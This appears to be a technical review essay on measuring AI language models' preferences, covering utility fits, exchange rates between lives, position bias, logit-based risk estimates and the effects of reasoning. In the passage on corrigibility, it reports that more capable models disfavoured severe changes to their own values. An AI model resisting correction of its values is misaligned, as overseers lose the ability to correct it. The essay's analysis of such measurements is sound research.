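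A less coherent model can even have a lower loss than a more coherent one. If a model splits every pair 99/1 and the best-fitting utilities predict the opposite split for one pair in twenty, its average loss is 0.28. On pairs that another model splits 80/20, the loss is at least 0.50, however coherent that model is.

In the first version, MMLU scores had a correlation of −0.77 with loss and 0.80 with confidence. Models with higher scores tended to choose more decisively, which could explain much of their better fit. Subtracting each pair's entropy from its loss would remove this effect.

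The revised version replaces loss with accuracy, the percentage of held-out pairs for which the utilities predict the model's preferred outcome. This is a better measure of coherence. Accuracy still depends slightly on decisiveness, because 20 answers can't reliably show which outcome a model prefers when its preference is weak. If the model has a 60% chance of choosing one outcome, the majority of its answers will favor that outcome only about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. If the chance is 80%, the majority will favor it 99.8% of the time.

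Accuracy also rose with MMLU score (correlation 0.76). For GPT-4o it was 92.0%, against 50.3% for a baseline that answered at random. Decisiveness alone could not produce this accuracy. A model could answer each question the same way every time, but if its answers to different questions followed no common ranking, utilities fitted to some of its choices would hardly predict the rest.

The test of cycles is easier to pass. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes an asteroid impact, a kayak and $500,000 will often differ so much in value that small inconsistencies won't change their order. GPT-4o's score, which Mazeika and colleagues plot on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to cycles in about 2.5% of triples. This low rate shows that the model has a rough ranking, but gives little information about how it compares outcomes of similar value.

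### How the fit sets the scale

Choices don't determine the zero or the unit of utility in Thurstone's model, so the researchers have to fix both by convention. The utilities they fit lie roughly between −3 and 3. The data can determine the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, and this depends on how often the language model's choices are inconsistent.

If the model always chooses the same way between any two options, the fit suffers from complete separation, as with the tea drinkers, and the sizes of the gaps between utilities remain almost entirely undetermined. Rescaling the utilities to a standard range hides this problem because the results then look like reasonable numbers instead of infinite ones.

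With only 20 answers per pair, a model can appear to always choose the same way on many pairs. If it chooses x all 20 times, the 95% lower bound on its true probability of choosing x is only 86%, which corresponds to a utility gap of 1.1 combined standard deviations. A pair with a true probability of 95% and a pair with one of 99.99% will often both produce 20 identical answers, although the utility gap is more than twice as large in the second. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that 20 answers give a coarse estimate of each frequency, but found in preliminary experiments that collecting more had little effect on the utilities. This is reassuring about the utilities as a whole, but it doesn't show that the data determine the gap between two particular outcomes.

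An observer can measure a large gap between the utilities of two outcomes by adding up smaller gaps, if enough other outcomes lie between them and the model's choices between neighbours vary. GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.3%. Suppose this figure held for randomly chosen pairs, the utilities followed a bell curve and every outcome had the same noise. Conditions for measuring gaps would then be excellent, because about 40% of all pairs would have a confidence below 95%, and the closest tenth, which the procedure favours when drawing new pairs, would all be below about 66%.

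But GPT-4o would have the same average if it made the same choice all 20 times on 81% of pairs and always answered "A" on the others, splitting them exactly 10 to 10. There would then be no intermediate frequencies. The truth probably lies between these extremes. When Mazeika and colleagues looked at a few of the pairs on which GPT-4o had less than 70% confidence, they often found that it favoured the letter "A" whatever the outcomes were. When a model does this, much of the noise in the fit is the effect of option order.

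The assumption of independent noise causes another problem. Savage's boy wavered between a pony and either bicycle but not between the two bicycles, which were easy to compare. Sums of money are also easy to compare, but a critic who reran the researchers' code found that the fitted utilities sometimes put $600,000 above $800,000, although the model would presumably choose correctly if asked directly. The researchers replied that asking about every pair mostly corrected the order of the sums, and that utilities from the smaller sample correlated at more than 0.90 with those from all pairs.

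Training can also change what a model's choice frequencies measure. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to imitate an assembly of simulated American citizens. Six citizens voted on each pair of outcomes, and the model was trained to match how often they chose each one. Its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. If five of the six citizens preferred an outcome, the model's target was to choose that outcome 83% of the time, however strongly each citizen felt. A utility fitted to the trained model would therefore partly measure disagreement between citizens.

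### Which results need more than an order

The first version states that coherent preferences determine utility up to a positive affine transformation, which would make the gaps between utilities meaningful. The revised version states that they determine it only up to a monotonic transformation, so any numbers in the same order would do. The revised statement is correct for preferences that are merely complete and transitive. The difference affects everything computed from the utilities. Meaningful gaps require either Thurstone's assumptions about noise or the axioms of expected utility.

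| Result | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Few cycles among three outcomes | Order |
| Accurate prediction of held-out choices | Order |
| Amount of delayed money worth $1,000 now | Order, over many amounts |
| Lotteries valued at their expected utility | Strength |
| Exchange rates from fitted curves | Strength |
| Opposition to changes in strong preferences | Strength |

A test with delayed money shows how much an observer can learn from the way a model ranks its options. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 immediately and 0.5 to 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the indifference point, the amount at which the model would switch. A hyperbolic discount curve fitted GPT-4o's indifference points closely, and an exponential one fitted poorly.

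By contrast, the expected-utility test can give a different result when the utility numbers change but their order does not. The test treats a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, as one more outcome, fits a utility to it, and compares that utility with the average utility of the prizes. If the prizes have utilities of 0 and 1 and the lottery has 0.5, the model passes. Squaring all three numbers preserves their order but lowers the lottery's utility to 0.25, so the model now fails, although it would make exactly the same choices.

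The gap between the two figures (the error) was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between MMLU score and error. The error also fell with capability when the model had to judge the probabilities itself, as with the winner of a future election, though the correlation was weaker. This is some evidence that the distances between fitted utilities are meaningful, because utilities based on wavering and utilities based on gambles need not have agreed. However, the agreement was loose. The chart of errors for lotteries with stated probabilities runs from about 0.3 to 1.0, which is large on a scale from −3 to 3.

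The last row of the table refers to a test of corrigibility, which here means accepting changes to one's values. The researchers described futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured the severity of each reversal by the gap in utility between the outcomes. More capable models tended to rate severe reversals lower relative to mild ones. This measure of severity is unreliable if the utility gaps are unreliable.

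### Exchange rates

To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues asked about outcomes in which various numbers of people from each country survive a terminal illness. They fitted a curve to the resulting utilities for each country:

U(N) = a × ln N + b,

where N is the number of people, a is how quickly utility rises with that number, and b is the utility of saving one person. The exchange rate is the number of people from one country whose utility equals that of a given number from another. Setting the two curves equal gives

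N₁ = exp((a₂ × ln N₂ + b₂ − b₁) / a₁).

If a is 0.5 for both countries and b is 0 for Japan and −1.15 for the United States, saving one Japanese person is worth as much as saving about ten Americans, since exp(1.15/0.5) ≈ 10. This exchange rate is the same for larger numbers because both curves have the same slope. If the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on how many people are saved.

Because the formula uses an exponential, a modest error in utility can become a large error in the rate. With a slope of 0.5, raising the difference between the curves by 0.3 multiplies the rate by 1.8. With a slope of 0.1, it multiplies the rate by 20. In the first version, a chart of how GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of particular individuals included a rate of 6.4 × 10²¹. A utility difference of 2.5 and a slope of 0.05 would produce a rate of that size. It would be more natural to conclude that the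 amount of wellbeing barely affected the model's choices than that the model valued one person sextillions of times as much as another.

Mazeika and colleagues discarded curves whose mean squared error exceeded 0.05. This removes erratic curves but not flat ones, which can fit very well. Even an acceptable curve can miss individual points by about 0.22 (the square root of 0.05). An error of that size is equivalent to a factor of 1.6 in the number of people when the slope is 0.5, and a factor of 9 when the slope is 0.1.

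The good fit of the logarithmic curves is still informative, since Thurstone's model didn't require them to fit. But an exchange rate is an indifference point, which an observer can find without a curve. He could ask the language model to choose between one Japanese life and two American lives, then raise the number of American lives to five, ten and twenty, and see where its choice switches. This uses only the order of the language model's preferences, and works best if it answers consistently. A switch near ten would confirm the fitted rate for that wording of the question.

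Estimates of how GPT-4o trades off lives from different countries vary. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, which used a similar method to test other models, gives the original result as about 20 American lives for one Nigerian life. The critic who reran the code with the original wording got about 12. In both cases GPT-4o ranked the countries in the same order, with Nigerian lives above Japanese lives and Japanese lives above American ones.

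### When a model always answers "A"

Mazeika and colleagues' main example of an order effect is a choice between $3,000 and a car. GPT-4o answers "A" whichever option comes first. It takes the money in both orders if the amount is $10,000, and the car in both orders if the amount is $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns the answers for $3,000 into a 50/50 split, which the researchers interpret as indifference. In their view, a model that has to choose between two equally good options can settle on one letter, just as a person might always tick the first box.

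They give three reasons. The effect becomes rarer in larger models, which have more confident preferences. It tends to favour the same letter across a model's uncertain choices, "A" for GPT-4o and "B" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. And utilities predict held-out choices much better when the researchers average over both orders.

In an online debate about the work, critics argued that option order sometimes affected the answer more than the model's preferences did. They said this suggested that the preferences were weak or that the questions measured something else. One critic proposed estimating the value of the favoured position as if it were another outcome. The same critic later agreed that always picking one letter could be a sensible way to express neutrality.

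The researchers' evidence doesn't distinguish indifference from a moderate preference hidden by a bias. Suppose a model follows the Boltzmann rule but also favours the letter "A". Its log-odds of choosing x are βΔ + c when x is listed first, as "A", and βΔ − c when x is listed second. Here Δ is the value of x minus the value of the other option, and c is the strength of the bias. The table uses c = 5.

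| βΔ | Chooses x when first | Chooses x when second | Average | Without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 4.7% | 52% | 88% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 27% | 63% | 98% |
| 6 | 99.998% | 73% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 99.9998% | 95% | 98% | 99.97% |

In the second row, the model has a clear preference for x, but an observer who samples ten answers in each order has a 61% chance of seeing only "A" and recording a tie. A large enough gap in value still overcomes the bias, as $10,000 did in the car example. Averaging over the two orders also improves predictions in this model, because it cancels the bias between options of similar value.

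The example does show that GPT-4o values the car at between $1,000 and $10,000. To find out whether $3,000 is an indifference point, an observer could raise the amount slightly. A model that is exactly indifferent at $3,000 and prefers more money to less should take $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it still always answers "A", then either position outweighs a small preference or the model has no settled preference between money and cars in this range. Mazeika and colleagues call the absence of a preference a preferential gap. It differs from indifference because a slight improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice.

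If an observer could estimate the two probabilities accurately, they could separate the bias from the preference by averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities. In the table, this recovers βΔ exactly. In a disputed case from the online debate, one critic reported that GPT-4o mini chose saving a person's life over receiving $30 only 32% of the time when the life came first, but 99.999% when it came second. Averaging the probabilities gives 66%, while averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 99.5%.

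The researchers got a different result for the first order. The model chose the life more than 95% of the time. When the critic tried the identical prompt again, the probabilities varied, sometimes favouring the money by about 60 to 40 and sometimes the life by about 90 to 10. A commercial model may not give the same probabilities each time, so log-odds estimates also need repeated measurements.

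### Changing the question

The prompt asks which state of the world the model prefers, without stating that choosing one outcome prevents the other. The critic argued that a model might therefore compare the outcomes as two pieces of news, and news can be unwelcome because of what it implies. For example, news that someone in the United States recovered from malaria implies that they caught it, which may indicate an outbreak because the disease is rare there. A model could rate this news below the recovery of a malaria patient in Nigeria without valuing American lives less.

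To test this, the critic reworded each option to include the deaths that would result from choosing it. For example, the option to save 600 Christians now mentioned that 500 Muslims would die, and the option to save 500 Muslims mentioned that 600 Christians would die. The exchange rates for GPT-4o fell sharply.

| Comparison | Original wording | With the cost stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
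| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

GPT-4o still ranked the groups in the same order, so the new wording mainly affected the strength of its apparent preferences. The new wording also greatly weakened GPT-4o mini's preferences between nationalities and between religions. GPT-4o's exchange rates changed so much that it is hard to treat the original ones as a fixed property of the model. The earlier robustness tests don't rule out such changes, because utilities from two wordings can be highly correlated across hundreds of varied outcomes and still imply very different exchange rates between a few similar ones.

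The researchers replied that they had meant to ask about the states of the world that news implies, and that the new wording described different states, so the utilities didn't have to match. They also reported that exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering. In the revised version, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that utilities from models with different beliefs are not perfectly comparable. For example, a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to the news of a cure.

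This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the conclusion about human lives. If the utilities concern news, a rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life doesn't show that the model would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person. An observer who wants to predict that decision should describe it to the model, including who would die.

The answer format also affects what the choices reveal. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked outright, even though its pairwise choices imply that it does. They regard the choices as evidence of values that the model doesn't acknowledge. But a model that would answer "equal" can't do so when only "A" and "B" are allowed. Slight associations with each country might then decide the choice every time, and 20 identical answers would look like a strong preference.

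Allowing "equal" as an answer would help distinguish these cases, though a model might also use it to avoid an uncomfortable question. The observer could check by making one option slightly better and seeing whether the model still answers "equal".

An observer could also ask the model for the exchange rate as a number. This would give a stated strength of preference even if the model never varies its choices, and the observer could check the numbers against one another. If one unit of x is worth five of y, and one of y is worth two of z, then one of x should be worth ten of z. Numbers that pass this check are consistent, but they may not match the model's choices.

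### Changing the outcome

A utility function should also predict how choices change when an outcome becomes better or worse. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with outcomes from the original list. They used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, making a seven-step ladder. A ladder about medical research might range from easing a symptom to curing a disease. Another model, GPT-5.5, checked whether the steps in each ladder were in a clear order, and 100 ladders passed.

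They then compared every step with the same 30 other outcomes, asking each question ten times in each order. If a model prefers a modest medical advance to some other outcome, it should also prefer a greater advance to that outcome. The percentage of answers favouring the ladder's outcome should therefore never fall from one step to the next. With 100 ladders and 30 comparison outcomes, each model took this test 3,000 times. The table shows how often models in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family passed.

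| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made every model more coherent, and the smallest model with reasoning was more coherent than the largest without it. The largest model was less coherent than the middle one both with and without reasoning, so coherence didn't simply increase with scale. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent these models' values are.

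Their results conflict less with the 92% accuracy for GPT-4o than they seem to. A ladder has six steps up, and a fall at any of them counts as a failure. If falls were independent, a fall at only 14% of steps would be enough to make GPT-5.4 without reasoning fail 59% of the time. The corresponding figure with reasoning is 9% of steps. A utility function could still predict most choices between randomly selected outcomes, because these usually differ more than neighbouring steps on a ladder.

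The test is more lenient in another respect, because a model can pass without showing any sensitivity to the change. This happens when a ladder's outcome is so attractive that it wins every comparison at all seven steps, or so unattractive that it always loses. Some passes are therefore weak evidence of coherence, particularly for a model whose choices rarely vary.

Option order may account for some of the failures. Ajayi and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer almost every time. When the model answers without reasoning, most results should be close to 0%, 50% or 100%, with 50% meaning that it always picked the same letter. A fall from 100% to 50% would mean the model chose the weaker version of an outcome in both orders but chose by position once the outcome was improved. Indifference can't easily explain this, because the better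 version should be further from a tie.

These failures matter most for comparisons between outcomes of similar value, and those comparisons also determine the scale of the fitted utilities. The failures aren't direct evidence about the curves behind the exchange rates, because Ajayi and colleagues left out outcomes that could vary only in quantity, such as saving some number of lives.

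## Reading preferences from a language model's internal scores

When a language model gives the same answer almost every time, sampled answers reveal little about how strongly it prefers that answer. Observers who run the model themselves can also read its logits, the raw scores it gives to every token it could write next. The sampling software turns these scores into probabilities with the Boltzmann rule. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) used logits to measure attitudes to financial risk.

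The researchers offered twelve models pairs of portfolios, each described by its expected annual return and standard deviation. For example, one portfolio might return 8% on average with a standard deviation of 20%, and the other 14% with a standard deviation of 35%. The model had to reply with a single token, "A" or "B", without reasoning first. Seven of the models were open-weight, so they could record the logits of both labels. For the five closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, they estimated risk attitudes from sampled answers.

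### Sampling as noisy choice

Let uᵢ be the logit of token i and T the sampling temperature, a setting that makes answers more or less random. The software picks token i with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σ exp(uⱼ / T).

Buchanan and Foster prove that this is the same as adding independent Gumbel noise, multiplied by T, to every logit and taking the token with the highest total. Suppose the noise on token i is e. Gumbel noise stays below a number z with probability exp(−exp(−z)), so token i beats token j with probability exp(−exp(−e) × exp((uⱼ − uᵢ) / T)). Multiplying over all the other tokens and averaging over e, with t = exp(−e), gives

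P(i) = ∫ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K, where K = Σ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ) / T).

The integral runs from 0 to infinity and the sum includes token i itself, so 1/K is the original formula.

Economists have long used this model of noisy choice for people, but they have to infer both the values and the noise from people's choices. With a language model, an observer can read the values directly and knows the noise because the software adds it. The software applies the temperature only after the model has computed its logits, so temperature can't affect an estimate based on them. As T approaches zero, the noise disappears, and an observer who sees only the answers can learn just the order of the logits.

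An earlier talk, *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), called the logit a "cardinal utility index" and described its match with the economists' model as exact. The match is exact, but it holds for every token a model writes, including the next word of a recipe. To interpret logits as values, the observer must also assume that the logit gap between "A" and "B" is proportional to the difference in value between the portfolios. The constant of proportionality, κ, is the model's scale. The inverse temperature β in the Boltzmann rule for these choices is then κ/T.

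### Two estimators

Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, has the value

V = μ − ρR, where R = σ² + μ²

and ρ is risk aversion. In the example, the riskier portfolio returns 6 points more, and its R is higher by 957. A model should therefore take it if ρ is below 6/957, or about 0.0063.

For open models, they fit a straight-line relationship to the logit gaps:

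u(A) − u(B) = α + κ × (difference in μ) − κρ × (difference in R).

The constant α is any advantage that "A" has because of its label or position. The slope on returns gives κ, and ρ is the slope on R divided by κ, with the sign reversed. For closed models, the same expression goes into the Boltzmann rule, and the estimated slopes are those that make the sampled answers most probable.

| Model | Scale (κ) | Risk aversion (ρ) | Data |
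|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.0045 | logits |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.0033 | logits |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.0031 | logits |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.0079 | logits |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.0048 | logits |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.0114 | logits |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.0091 | logits |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.004 | samples |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 0.004 | samples |
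| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.004 | samples |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.007 | samples |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 0.005 | samples |

All twelve models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. In the example, the fitted values predict that Qwen 3 14B would usually choose the riskier portfolio and GPT-4o the safer one.

The models' scales differ much more than their risk aversion. Suppose one portfolio is worth 5 more than another, roughly equivalent to five extra points of return. The log-odds of choosing it are 5 × 0.039 = 0.195 for Llama 3.1 8B and 5 × 1.482 = 7.41 for Gemma 4, so Llama chooses it with a probability of about 0.55 and Gemma with a probability of about 0.9994.

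A hundred sampled answers would place Llama's log-odds between roughly −0.2 and 0.6, a crude estimate but one with an upper limit. Gemma would have a 94% chance of giving the same answer all hundred times, and the observer could then conclude only that its log-odds are at least 3.5. Measuring Llama's gap to within 10% would take about 10,600 samples because its choices are so noisy. For Gemma, it would take about 16,500 samples to see even ten exceptions. The observer can get both gaps from the logits by running each model once.

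Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same risk aversion, 0.0001, but with target scales of 1, 2 and 4. They recovered scales of 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. A developer can therefore quadruple a model's logit gaps while aiming for the same ranking of portfolios, so the difference in scale between Gemma and Llama doesn't mean that Gemma cares 38 times as much about money. As with people, an observer can compare gaps within one model, if its scale is constant, but not between models.

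They also tested whether their estimator could recover a risk aversion they had trained towards. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each target is about four of their reported standard errors from its estimate. The differences are still small in practice. Because the training pushed the logit gaps towards the formula the estimator assumes, the test shows that the estimator works when the formula holds, but it can't show that an ordinary model's logits follow the formula.

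### Why samples can still reveal risk aversion

An observer with only samples can estimate ρ well even if he can't estimate the scale. In the sampled data, the slope on returns is κ/T and the slope on R is −κρ/T. Dividing the second slope by the first cancels κ and T and leaves −ρ.

The estimate depends on varying the menus. Every pair of portfolios has a break-even risk aversion, such as 0.0063 in the example. If a model always takes the riskier portfolio when the break-even is 0.005 and always takes the safer one when it is 0.004, its risk aversion lies between 0.004 and 0.005. The reasoning is the same as in a search for an indifference point, and it works even if the model always makes the same choice from a given menu.

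Buchanan and Foster started with 170 portfolios, which make 14,365 pairs. They excluded pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, since every risk-averse model would choose the same way. An algorithm then added menus one at a time, always picking the one that most increased

mean(Δμ²) × mean(ΔR²) − [mean(Δμ × ΔR)]²,

where Δμ and ΔR are the differences between the two portfolios. Statisticians call this a D-optimal design. The expression is large when the portfolios differ a lot in both respects and the two differences don't rise and fall together. It is zero if Δμ and ΔR always have the same ratio, because every menu then has the same break-even and the observer learns only which side of it the model is on.

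This design suits logits better than samples. A sampled choice provides little information when the options on a menu differ greatly in value, so Buchanan and Foster recommend a second round of menus near the estimated indifference point. They didn't run one, because they wanted comparable menus for all models. Instead, they offered each closed model 400 pairs in both orders and sampled 20 answers each time, for a total of 16,000 answers per model. The standard error of the scale was still 12% of its value for GPT-4o and 18% for Gemini.

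The same approach works with other attributes. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between hotel rooms that differed in price, floor, view and four other features. The amount a model would pay for a feature is the slope on that feature divided by the slope on price, with the sign reversed. The study used a temperature of zero, so the answers to a given menu hardly varied, but 240 different menus were enough for meaningful estimates from three large models. The estimated scale would mean little in such a study, because with almost no sampling noise, any apparent randomness must come mostly from considerations that the formula leaves out.

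Reusens and colleagues left out several smaller models. Some always chose the first room, whatever it offered, and some appeared to prefer higher prices.

### Choosing between identical portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested all 170 portfolios in menus where both options were the same, and many models chose almost deterministically. This result limits the use of logits more than any other. A model with no preference between the labels should give each a probability of 50%, but Qwen 3 14B gave its favoured label an average of 99.95%, and Gemma 4 gave its own more than 99.99%. GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet also chose one label nearly every time.

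A large logit gap can therefore appear even when the model values both options equally. To correct for this, Buchanan and Foster presented each menu again with the portfolios swapped and took half the difference between the two A-minus-B gaps, which cancels any constant advantage for "A". This is the same correction as averaging the log-odds of forced choices over both orders. Logits make it practical, because an observer who drew 20 samples in each order might well see only "A".

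The correction works if position has the same effect in both presentations of a pair, even if the effect varies between pairs, as it did here. For Qwen 3 14B, the effect was about 7.7 logits between identical portfolios but averaged 1.4 on the menus used for estimation. For Qwen 3 8B, it averaged 0.3 logits in favour of "A" on the D-optimal menus and about 1.0 against "A" on randomly chosen ones.

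Buchanan and Foster write that this bias has no economic consequence, because it appears only when the portfolios are identical. Their further tests of the seven open models contradict this. The models never picked the same position in both orders when one portfolio was better in both respects, but they did so for 14% of pairs that traded return against risk and 42% of pairs with nearly equal fitted values. Position effects of this size also occur outside portfolio choices. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments in which models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions, and found that order decided a median of 40% of items across 27 runs.

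### Adding a worse option

Another test added a third portfolio, C, with a lower return and a higher risk than both A and B. If the logits are fixed, the Boltzmann rule keeps the odds of A against B the same whatever other options are offered. But adding C changes the prompt, so the model computes new logits, which can change the odds.

The odds changed for every model. Buchanan and Foster report the change as a score, which is 1 if the odds stayed the same and approaches 0 as the change grows. Gemma 4 scored 0.12, a fifteenfold change in the odds, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92, a change of about 17%. If the log-odds of A over B had been 4, a fifteenfold change could lower A's probability from 98% to 78% or raise it to 99.9%.

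These scores exaggerate the difference between models, because a model with a larger scale has larger logit gaps of every kind. Dividing each typical shift by the model's scale converts the shift to points of expected return. The conversion is approximate because the published scores are averages.

| Model | Favoured label, identical portfolios | Advantage in points of return | Change in odds from adding C | Change in points of return |
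|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | over 99.99% | over 7 | 15.4 times | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 99.95% | 12 | 5.2 times | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 99.3% | 16 | 2.1 times | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 1.6 | 5.1 times | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87% | 12 | 1.6 times | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 96% | 31 | 1.4 times | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 9 | 1.2 times | 4.2 |

By this measure, the third option affected Gemma 4 the least of the seven. Llama 3.1 8B shows almost no position bias between identical portfolios, but that bias is considerable relative to its weak response to returns.

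The models did well on other tests. All twelve preferred a portfolio that was better in both respects, and between 86% and 100% of the chains tested were transitive. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ordering of portfolios is relatively stable but the strength of its preferences is not, and that this instability changes choices only when the model is nearly indifferent. The instability still matters to an observer who wants to measure how strong a preference is. He can read a logit gap to many decimal places, but an irrelevant option may change it by as much as several points of return would.

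### Whether logits are comparable across prompts

The estimates assume that a model's scale is the same for every prompt. Buchanan and Foster tested this by replacing the D-optimal menus with random ones, which raised the estimated scale of the open models by 7% to 47%. This would happen if logit gaps grow less than proportionally when portfolios differ greatly, because the D-optimal design favours pairs of very different portfolios. Estimated risk aversion changed by at most 12%, because a change in scale that affects both slopes equally cancels out.

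Rewording the prompt was more disruptive. The table shows four models' estimated risk aversion when the same menus appeared in the original wording, in slightly different sentences, and as a compact table.

| Model | Original | Compact table | Different sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
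| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

In the example with a break-even of 0.0063, the fitted values predict that the last three models would choose the safer portfolio under the original wording and the riskier one under the third wording. So the order of preference is less stable than the main conclusion suggests, at least for portfolios that trade return against risk. Gemma 4 was the sharpest of the open models and among the most consistent.

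Even a stable logit gap might not measure strength of preference. Someone who always takes 6 cents over 5 finds the options easy to compare, even though the extra cent matters little, and a model could have a large logit gap for a similar reason. Reading logits removes sampling error, but the observer still has to decide whether a larger gap means a stronger preference.

### When providers hide the scores

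Companies seldom release the weights of their best models, but some provide the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, the difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so log probabilities are just as useful here. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies models that check other models' reasoning, calls a sampled yes-or-no verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the underlying probability. It also mentions a commercial service that returns only the 20 most likely tokens. The difference can still be calculated if both labels are among them.

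It can be hard to tell whether a model's probabilities are available. Buchanan and Foster write that OpenAI's service doesn't provide them, but Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had already used them from the same version of GPT-4o in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Unless access changed between the two studies, much of Buchanan and Foster's sampling for that model may have been unnecessary.

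### Choice after reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of an answer y to a question x then depends on every reasoning text z that the model might write, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) sets out:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z).

Suppose a model's reasoning favours A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the model then gives the favoured answer with a probability of 99.9%. Overall, it answers A about 70% of the time, so the log-odds of A are about 0.85. But after any one piece of reasoning, the logits will differ by about 6.9 in favour of whichever answer that reasoning favoured. This gap measures how closely the answer follows the reasoning, but gives almost no information about how often the reasoning favours A.

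There is good evidence that final answers become this certain. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which of two responses was better, with 0 and 1 standing for the two verdicts. The standard deviation of its verdict averaged 0.065 when it answered at once and 0.002 when it explained itself first. The lost variation had been useful, since GPT-4o agreed with human preferences in 90.5% of cases without an explanation and 88.6% with one. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar loss of variation in models that answer questions about images. A model that had already reasoned and answered once was almost certain to give the same answer when asked to do both again, but it did not become more accurate.

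The variability moves into the reasoning, where researchers can measure it by stopping the model partway and letting it finish many times. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb et al., 2026) did this with sixteen open-weight models on four sets of mostly mathematical questions. It defines the moment of commitment as the point after which one answer's probability stays above a threshold, such as 80%. That moment varied widely, even for one model on one set of questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) resampled 50 times from each step and found that when models gave a wrong answer, it had seldom been inevitable from the start. Both studies used questions with correct answers, so they show where in the reasoning a choice becomes settled but not how models settle preferences.

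A model's answer without reasoning can also differ from its answer after reasoning. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that one model took "some" to mean "some but not all" in 36% of items with no reasoning, 57% after 32 tokens of reasoning and none once it had finished reasoning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that with more reasoning, several models, though not all, were less likely to put protecting a particular subject ahead of the physical consequences. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models answering without reasoning often chose between gambles with little regard to expected winnings, and that expected winnings affected their choices more when they reasoned.

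When Buchanan and Foster had four of their open models explain themselves before answering, the scale rose for all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.039 to 0.182. Risk aversion fell for two models and rose for the other two. The position effect also grew in size for all four and changed direction for one.

By contrast, Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found less position bias with reasoning. They sampled answers to 18 dilemmas and counted a model as locked on a dilemma if it mostly gave the same letter in both orders of the options. Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 39% of dilemmas without reasoning and 22% with it. An indifferent model would look locked on about 34% by chance. The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't establish a general effect of reasoning. Won and colleagues caution that answers given after reasoning don't necessarily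 reflect the model's true values.

To learn the preferences of a model that reasons, an observer therefore has to sample whole responses. Averaging the final probabilities over many responses helps little, because nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1. Temperature also does more than rescale the log-odds, because it affects every token of the reasoning and can change the model's conclusion. If the model reaches the same conclusion 999 times in 1,000, the observer must again wait for exceptions or vary the menu. Varying the menu works only if the model's choice changes at some point. In *Sparks of Rationality*, some models steered towards fear almost never gambled, so no stable curve could fit their choices.

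### Looking further inside

A preference may also be detectable in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B which of two tasks they would rather do. They fitted a utility to each task from these choices, then trained a probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict the utility from the task's text alone. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The probe scores one task at a time, so its score can't depend on which option came first.

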